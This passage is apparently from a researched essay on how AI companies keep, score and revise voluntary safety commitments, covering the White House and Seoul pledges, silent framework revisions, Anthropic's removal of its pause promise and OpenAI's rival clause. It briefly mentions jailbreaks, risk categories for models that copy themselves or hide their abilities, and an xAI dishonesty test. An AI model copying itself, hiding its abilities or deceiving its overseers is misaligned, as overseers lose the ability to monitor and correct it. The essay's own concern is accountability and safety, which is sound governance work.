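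Many people suspect the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of developers who ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. The Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could save the leading companies a lot of money and, if its rules also bound newcomers, protect their position.

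Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, and one recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many did want guidance, for instance through business review letters, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a plan before companies carry it out. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

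Mutual confidence might be enough for each company to adopt the tests its rivals use, or to delay a model on its own judgement, and either step carries little legal risk. Confidence alone cannot secure a binding pause, and arranging one among themselves would expose the companies to serious legal risk. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that obliges every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. He also thinks it is the least likely solution in the near term.

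## Do companies do what they promised?

AI companies have mostly kept the promises that only required publishing a document. On promises that required computing power or tight security, they have either done worse or withheld the evidence. Three groups of researchers have scored the companies in detail. Two promises were also specific enough to check directly: the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks, and OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research.

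### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House commitments of 2023 are so vague that anyone checking compliance must first devise a test. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text, and applies them to all 16 signatories. For example, the red-teaming commitment became three indicators: whether a company red-teams its own models, whether it brings in outsiders to do so, and whether the tests cover every danger on the White House's list.

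A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and at first disagreed on 117 of them, nearly a quarter. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

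In one of the vaguest phrases, companies commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Anthropic scored 0 because, although its publications described safety work as a key goal of the whole company, the researchers found nothing about a trust and safety team's powers or budget. Google scored 1 because it described trust and safety assessments as part of its launch preparations. The indicator only compares what the two companies wrote, so Anthropic's team may have been just as powerful as Google's.

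The companies earned 53% of the points on average, or 52% according to Wang and colleagues' October 2025 abstract. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13% (four of 30 points), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed that September. The gap is probably due more to the type of company than to the signing date, though early signatories may also have been keener. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, and those six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Large frontier developers employ safety researchers and publish long technical reports, while many of the September signatories mainly sell software or services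 built on AI.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper's detailed tables list Palantir with full marks here instead of zero, which would raise the average to 23%.) The three indicators were whether a company keeps its weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insiders who might steal them, and gives access only to staff who need it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points.

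The companies did best on watermarking, averaging 92%, partly because a company that makes no audio or images received those points automatically. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. All sixteen companies also earned a point for joining a forum for sharing safety information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, based on agreements that let the institute examine their models. An average means little on its own when it gives joining a consortium the same weight as opening a model to government testers, so the scores for individual commitments are more informative.

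### Who met the Seoul deadline?

By the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, ten of the original sixteen Seoul signatories had published a safety framework, if a draft from xAI counts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver had done so months earlier. The other six, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in roughly the final week before the summit.

Of the remaining companies, IBM summarised its existing governance practices but gave no framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework about AI that runs on its devices, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The list also shows that Inflection, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI published nothing.

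Four more companies joined the pledge after the Seoul summit. Of these, Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax did not. In total, twelve of the twenty signatories published frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having broken their commitment. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral had still not published a framework in July 2026, seventeen months after the deadline.

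The record looks worse if companies are also judged on whether their frameworks contain what they promised. The Midas Project (2025), a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their word, checked each signatory against every component of the Seoul commitments. It found that ten of the original sixteen had failed on at least one, including Meta, which had published its framework on time. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. xAI said in its draft that it would publish a revised policy within three months, but it took six.

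### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can publish a framework on time and still promise very little in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers work or have worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management.

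These scores measure what a framework commits a company to, not whether the company does it. One criterion is whether the framework defines how much risk the company will accept. Every AI company scored below 25% on this, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Aircraft designers, by contrast, usually have to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps, including pausing development.

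Aviation had decades of accidents and statistics to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural for a field as young as AI. Their most useful result avoids this problem by comparing the companies with each other: a company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had written down for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The room for improvement is largest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Companies can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without a scientific breakthrough. If the industry agreed to copy its own best practices, the typical framework would improve a great deal, though it would still fall far short of the standard in aviation.

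Compliance is also harder to judge when scores are low, because a company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its word whether or not it pauses.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to do the research covered by its 20% pledge of July 2023. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

The team lasted less than a year. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20%. They also said OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. These sources were anonymous and may have been aggrieved,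 but their account fits what Leike wrote.

In August 2024 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", as it had said in July 2023. This differed from the 2023 promise because "safety efforts" could include everyday work such as keeping ChatGPT from giving harmful answers, which the company needs for its product anyway. Altman also left out the words "secured to date", which would make the amount far larger if he meant to drop that limit. OpenAI has not published enough information for outsiders to check whether it kept either version of the promise.

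Strictly speaking, OpenAI hasn't broken the original promise, because it has until July 2027 to use the computing power. But the announcement also invited researchers to apply to the new team. People who joined because of the 20% had good reason to expect a large share of it while the team existed, and according to the available accounts, they didn't get it.

### The AI Safety Index of 2026

All of this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more recent and covers much more than a single pledge. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. This fourth edition of its index was still the latest in early December.

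Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the American school scale, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

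| Company | Overall grade | Score | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | yes | yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | yes | yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | yes | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | no | no |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | no | no |
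| Mistral | F | 0.33 | yes | no |

The leading companies earned their best grades for sharing information, where Anthropic got a B+ and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-. They earned their worst for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control. No company got more than a D+ in that category. The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all revised their frameworks in ways that weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous.

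According to the index, Anthropic and Meta had put most of what their frameworks describe into practice, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still working on it. OpenAI had published its first framework two and a half years earlier.

Mistral, which received an F, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open models, whose weights anyone can download and adapt (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral argued that open models let customers build in the safety controls they need and let outsiders examine the models. The complaint has some merit, since one indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing its safeguards by further training, which is very hard to do once the weights are public. But Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models, and both scored more than twice as high. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral never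 published the framework it promised in Seoul, since Meta published one while it was the best-known developer of open models in the West.

### Missing evidence and flattering evidence

Two of the three scoring exercises depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so a secretive company scores much like a careless one. This affects the scores for model weight security most, because a company with excellent defences has good reason not to describe them, and only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company without any obvious harm, so the others could probably disclose more. The Future of Life Institute left the protection of weights out of its index because companies disclosed so little about it. The 17% average is therefore good evidence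 that the public can't verify the promise, but we can't infer much from it about how easy the weights are to steal.

Chinese companies may lose points because their government sets many of the rules that American companies write for themselves, which gives them less reason to publish voluntary promises. The index's experts received a summary of Chinese regulation to help them allow for this difference. But the difference doesn't excuse Z.ai, which did voluntarily promise to publish a framework.

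Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. A year after the first companies signed the White House commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described bounty programmes for reporting flaws at Google, Microsoft and Meta that excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks to make a model ignore its safeguards. Wang and colleagues still gave all three the point for including AI in their bounty programmes. They also gave OpenAI every point for red-teaming, but according to Transformer, the company had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, into a single week. A whistleblower said that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports, so their scores could not reflect these accounts.

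Information sharing has the same weakness. OpenAI got full marks for it under the White House commitments, yet in 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute that no written policy required it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information on threats, but did not say which companies had done so or what they had shared.

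The index uses press reports and court cases, and its experts found several companies whose treatment of whistleblowers didn't match their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing an agreement that barred a critic from disparaging it. Decoupling would produce gaps like these. They become public only when someone sues or talks to a reporter, so the index probably misses many more.

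### Do the graders' own aims matter?

The graders have their own aims, and some of the index's indicators reflect them. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the ban or declining to help its critics. Axios noted that several of the experts have long voiced serious concern about advanced AI. They include Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who warned a UN conference about the technology that same week. SaferAI and the Midas Project also exist to press companies into stronger commitments.

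This bias affects how low the grades are more than how the companies rank. Four companies appear in both the index and the study of the White House commitments. The index ranks them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The study used a fixed checklist and different evidence, but its ranking differs only in putting OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. Like the index, Stelling and colleagues put Anthropic first, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the index borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its section on frameworks.

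Companies' scores depend almost entirely on the standard used. OpenAI gets 83% from researchers who required only minimal public evidence of each action, and a C from experts who judged whether its practices are good enough for the dangers they foresee. Anthropic gets 34% when it is compared with nuclear power. Headlines saying that companies keep "half" of their promises, or that they all "fail", mostly reflect the choice of standard.

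### Did the promises cause the conduct?

A company can score well by doing what it would have done anyway. All sixteen White House signatories reported their models' capabilities, which companies also do to advertise their models. OpenAI promised to red-team its models in July 2023, but it had already brought in more than 50 outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it that March. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored higher because the commitments matched their existing business practices.

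Isolating the effect of a promise requires comparing the same companies before and after they signed, or comparing signatories with similar companies that didn't sign. The study of the White House commitments does neither. The index allows a crude version of the second comparison, because two of its nine companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul commitments. They average 0.67, while the three weakest signatories, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral, average 0.62, even though signing raises a company's score. Among companies with little interest in safety, then, signing made no visible difference to overall practice, but five companies are far too few to settle the question, and the two that didn't sign are both Chinese.

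The Seoul deadline is the best evidence that a promise changed what companies did. Six companies published their first frameworks within about a week of each other, just before a date they had accepted nine months earlier. Upcoming European regulation would have pushed some of them to write a framework eventually, but it doesn't explain why Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all did so in early February 2025.

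## What happens to the promises when companies revise them?

A company that has promised not to release a dangerous model without certain safeguards can finish the safeguards, hold back the model, or change the promise. Once it changes the promise, it is again in compliance. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic calls its safety framework a "living document". The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

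A scorecard that compares a company's conduct with its current promises will miss such changes, because it leaves out promises the company has dropped. Somebody has to compare the old and new versions to find the changes.

### How many changes do companies announce?

In *Silent Revision*, Louis Yiven Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute looked at the twelve companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Seven of them had published more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions containing 710 commitments in total. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so "we may consult outside experts" would count.

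For each commitment in the older version, Zhu checked whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or deleted it, or moved it to another document, and then looked for new commitments. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. If so, the company had announced the change. If the account named the commitment or its general area but not what happened to it, the change was partly announced. Otherwise it was silent. The silent revision rate has two forms:

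- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0, for example, involved 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 58/86, or 67%. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes Anthropic did not announce at all, is 27/86, or 31%.

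Four of the twelve pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of its changes, so they have no rate. The other eight pairs contain 392 material changes. Readers of the companies' accounts could not identify 252 of these (64%) on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
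| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

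The gap between the two rates comes from announcements like Google DeepMind's (2025) that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its thresholds. One of the old definitions described AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The new one describes a substantial speedup compared with "historical rates". Readers of the announcement would know to check the definitions, but wouldn't guess that Google DeepMind had removed the only number from this one.

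Publishing a redline, a marked-up copy showing every deletion and insertion, solves the problem, but a long explanation doesn't. Anthropic explained version 3.0, its largest revision, in more than 14,000 words but didn't publish a redline for it. It has published redlines for five other revisions. Zhu left those five out of the 64%, so the figure makes Anthropic look somewhat less open than it is.

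Companies sometimes revise a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced this way. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta's March 2025 edit narrowed its framework from covering models that match or exceed the frontier to covering only those that exceed it.

### Do the changes mostly weaken the promises?

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, including xAI's, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That figure leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added as the frameworks grew longer. If each addition counts as a gain, the companies added or strengthened 249 commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230. But that tally isn't very informative either, because it gives a new reporting duty the same weight as a deleted promise to stop training, and a third of the additions come from a single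 revision by Meta.

Zhu also found that companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies mention the areas they have loosened about as often as the ones they have tightened, but less often make clear that they loosened them. The statistical evidence for this is also weaker than it appears, because Zhu's test treats 241 changes as independent although they come from only eight revisions. In four of those revisions, the company strengthened four commitments or fewer.

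Language models did most of the coding. The first was a Claude model, whose developer, Anthropic, wrote one of the policies being coded. Zhu, whose own hypothesis was being tested, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded independently. Other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material but much less on which ones a company had announced. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. But the strict rate drops to 49% when whole sections are counted instead of single commitments.

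A company can make a silent change without meaning to hide it. People who write changelogs describe what they set out to do, and they may be prouder of a new reporting system than of a deleted clause. Zhu points out that the pattern fits decoupling, because an organisation that displays a policy to outsiders has reason to emphasise what it has added. It is hard to say whether 64% is unusually high, because nobody has a comparable figure for another industry.

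### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Companies announced some of the most important changes. Anthropic, for example, explained at length why it was removing the clause that had made its Responsible Scaling Policy famous.

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Under the softer second version, from October 2024, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready. The chief executive and the responsible officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu counts this as a silent weakening, while Anthropic said in its changelog that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate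 safeguards.

Anthropic had some basis for that description. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with that commitment and still included a pause. If a model in training proved at least as capable as one that required the "ASL-3" security standard, Anthropic would stop training it until the standard was in place. ASL-3 is a set of protections against theft of the model and against its misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

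Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead and has no strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, it will wait, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can make that strong argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

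These are the two situations in which a developer loses least by waiting. A developer far ahead can delay somewhat without losing much, and a developer whose rivals are all careful is unlikely to lose much by being careful too. Version 3.0 contains no commitment to stop when several companies are close together and one of them is reckless, which is the case people worry about most. In terms of the assurance game, Anthropic has promised to wait if it is confident that everyone else will, but has withdrawn its promise to wait alone.

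Anthropic made other changes in the same revision:

- It deleted its promise to delete a model's weights if it couldn't otherwise secure them.
- It replaced full assessments, triggered by a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements, with Risk Reports every three to six months. Its announcement gave the new schedule but didn't mention dropping the fourfold trigger.
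- It stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not announce this.
- It moved its security audits to a separate compliance document, where the description is less specific. The old text called for independent testing by well-known experts, whereas the new one describes regular tests and independent reviews. It did not announce this either.
- It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it explicitly does not treat as hard commitments.
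- It added outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.
- It now requires approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests were much less decisive than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

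Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. It had expected the thresholds to create agreement about danger, so that a model reaching one would persuade other companies and governments to act. Apart from some slight effect, this "did not play out in practice". The admission is significant because Anthropic did most to promote thresholds, and it is another sign that companies adopt written commitments more readily than they restrain themselves.

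The third reason was that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose. It also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

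In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word. Some also decided that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Many expected Anthropic to make some effort in future, but nothing that interfered much with its business plans. If Anthropic can't make such a commitment, the argument goes, no other company has much reason to.

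Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so it didn't break the policy's terms. But the critics are right that the promise was meant to hold under competitive pressure. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes the old policy as a commitment to keep its models' risks acceptable "without regard to" what other developers did. That slightly overstates how firm it was, because since October 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. Still, employees, recruits and officials who relied on the promise had been told how Anthropic would behave under competitive pressure, and Anthropic withdrew it because of that pressure.

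The prediction about business plans has been less accurate. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei lists the company's recent steps as voluntary actions. That makes them good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, but customers and rivals have no rule for predicting when it will do so again.

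Later versions have not restored the old promise. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that version 3.1, from April, made clearer that the company is free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The company could already do this, and the clarification does not require it to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In early December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current.

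### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI has also made its safeguards depend partly on its competitors' behaviour. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a clause that lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI listed the clause as item 11 of 12 in the changelog. Fortune (2025) reported objections to it, quoting Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute.

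There is a sensible case for the clause because, if anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI annoys legitimate users by blocking similar questions and prevents little harm. But one of the clause's main conditions is that OpenAI must judge that its adjustment would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This condition is easiest to meet in the circumstances that trigger the clause, because a second dangerous model adds less risk once the first is freely available.

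OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, but the margin can be small. If other companies reason similarly, one careless release can lower standards across the industry without any company breaking its framework. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. An industry consensus on conditional caution can therefore let the least cautious company determine how far the others lower their standards.

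OpenAI stopped testing specifically for persuasion in the same revision. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" on the persuasion scale. Under the old rules, that was the highest rating a model could have after safeguards and still be released. OpenAI also added categories, including ones for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities.

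The changelog omitted some changes. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its model releases, but version 2 has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. Under a new footnote, models derived from one below the High threshold, for instance by further training, will ordinarily need no additional safeguards.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework covers only dangers that someone has already named and can measure. A danger must also be plausible, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion doesn't fit these criteria well, which gives OpenAI a principled reason for dropping it, but neither would any other danger that builds up gradually. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it is vague about how sure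 OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and noted that OpenAI hadn't yet decided how to respond to models at the Critical level.

That omission became important in August 2026, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity. A companion document published in May had explained how OpenAI's practices fitted new laws, but still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) now announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite, needed because models were approaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached Critical. At the end of that month, according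 to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

### Did the companies learn, or did the rules begin to bind?

Companies say they revise their commitments because they have learned more, and early rules for a poorly understood technology were bound to contain mistakes. Critics see companies accepting strict rules before those rules limit what they can do, then loosening them once they do. The two explanations are hard to separate because a company learns most about a rule when it first has to apply it, which is also when the rule starts to limit the company.

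The timing of a revision is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than it may seem. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. Revising the policy so soon afterwards looks suspicious, but an honest company would also be likely to discover that a threshold was unclear as its models approached it.

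A small case from 2024 has the same ambiguity. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. One could check this explanation by comparing the quality of the tests before and after the change. The extension reflected a lesson learned if testers used the extra time to probe the models harder, but it only loosened the rule if they ran the same tests half as often.

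A company that finds it chose the wrong number should be able to propose a better one, or at least a different test that outsiders can check. Google DeepMind instead removed the "2x" from its threshold. xAI had required its models to be dishonest less than half the time on a standard test, which was a crude limit but one that a model could fail. In June 2026 it replaced that requirement with general language about acceptable risk, and gave no explanation.

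Another test of a revision is whether the company could have known its reason when it made the promise. Anthropic's discovery that biological tests gave ambiguous results was new, and it justifies redrawing the thresholds but not removing the pause, since Anthropic could have kept applying safeguards whenever it was unsure, as it says it had been doing. The reasons that bear on the pause are competition and the disadvantage of acting alone. Anthropic knew about both in 2023, and says it recognised then that it probably couldn't meet the later requirements by itself. It learned later that governments would not help. So Anthropic seems to have removed the pause mainly because keeping it would have put the company at a disadvantage, though it was unusually candid about this and acted before the rule had required it to pause.

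OpenAI's clause on rivals is similar, because no model test shows that a company's safeguards should depend on its competitors'. The evidence on its later conduct is more favourable. When Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI tightened its security and slowed some training before rewriting the document.

The best evidence of a company's motives would be internal records showing whether the staff who ran the tests or people worried about a launch date asked for the change. Outsiders rarely see such records, and the new laws that make companies explain their revisions don't require them. But a company can make its motives easier to judge by preserving the old text. In version 3.0, Anthropic committed to trying not to lower its Roadmap goals merely because it couldn't reach them, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of goals it has completed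 or meaningfully modified. One of these goals, which Anthropic completed in October 2026, almost three months early, was to build an internal method for breaking its own safeguards that matched or exceeded all the participants in its bounty programme.

How companies act after circumstances change would also be informative. If Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause only because rivals would not stop, it should accept a firm one once they credibly agree to stop. OpenAI's next framework offers a more immediate test, because Astra has already reached the Critical level in version 2, which requires safeguards while such a model is still in development. A new version that spells out those safeguards would support the claim that OpenAI is learning, but one that moves the Critical level above Astra would need a very good explanation.

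## Have commitments changed decisions to train or release a model?

Safety frameworks have changed how companies protected a few models, and OpenAI's framework probably helped slow the development of Astra in August 2026. No frontier developer has announced that it gave up a model because of a commitment. Most of the delays and restrictions that companies have announced since 2025 either followed an accident or went beyond what the companies had promised, so they don't show that commitments caused the caution.

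Companies also held models back before they had frameworks. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose not to release it then. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before launching it in March 2023, several months ahead of the White House commitments.

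### Four tests

A case is good evidence that a commitment changed a decision if it passes four tests:

1. The promise came first and called for what the company did.
2. The decision cost the company something, such as sales, time or computing power.
3. The company would probably have acted otherwise without the promise.
4. Outsiders can check what the company did.

The third test is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe how the same company would have acted without its framework. The best substitute is to compare how a company treated two models at about the same time, when it thought only one might have reached a threshold.

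| Case | Main effect | Promise came first | Costly | Promise made the difference | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | extra safeguards | yes | somewhat | probably | partly |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | extra safeguards | yes | somewhat | partly | partly |
| OpenAI's open-weight models, July 2025 | delay | partly | slightly | unclear | partly |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | restricted release | no | unclear | no | yes |
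| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer 2026 | delay | no | yes | probably not | barely |
| Astra, August 2026 | delay | yes | yes | probably | partly |
| Anthropic's training pauses, summer 2026 | delay | no | yes | probably not | barely |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | delay | no | unclear | probably not | barely |

Grouped by main effect, these cases include two of extra safeguards, one restricted release, five delays and no refusals to build a model. Astra is counted as a delay, but it could also count as a case of extra safeguards or a restricted release, because OpenAI added safeguards to it and limited access to its strongest hacking abilities.

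### Extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections, the first time it had used them. These included filters that checked conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction. In a small trial, people who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the threshold for these protections, but it decided that it could no longer rule out the danger and applied them as a precaution.

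Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without these protections. Both models faced the same competitors and customers, so the company probably treated them differently because of how it assessed each one against its framework. A company without a framework might also have taken more care with its stronger model, but it would have had less reason to do so before the evidence was clear.

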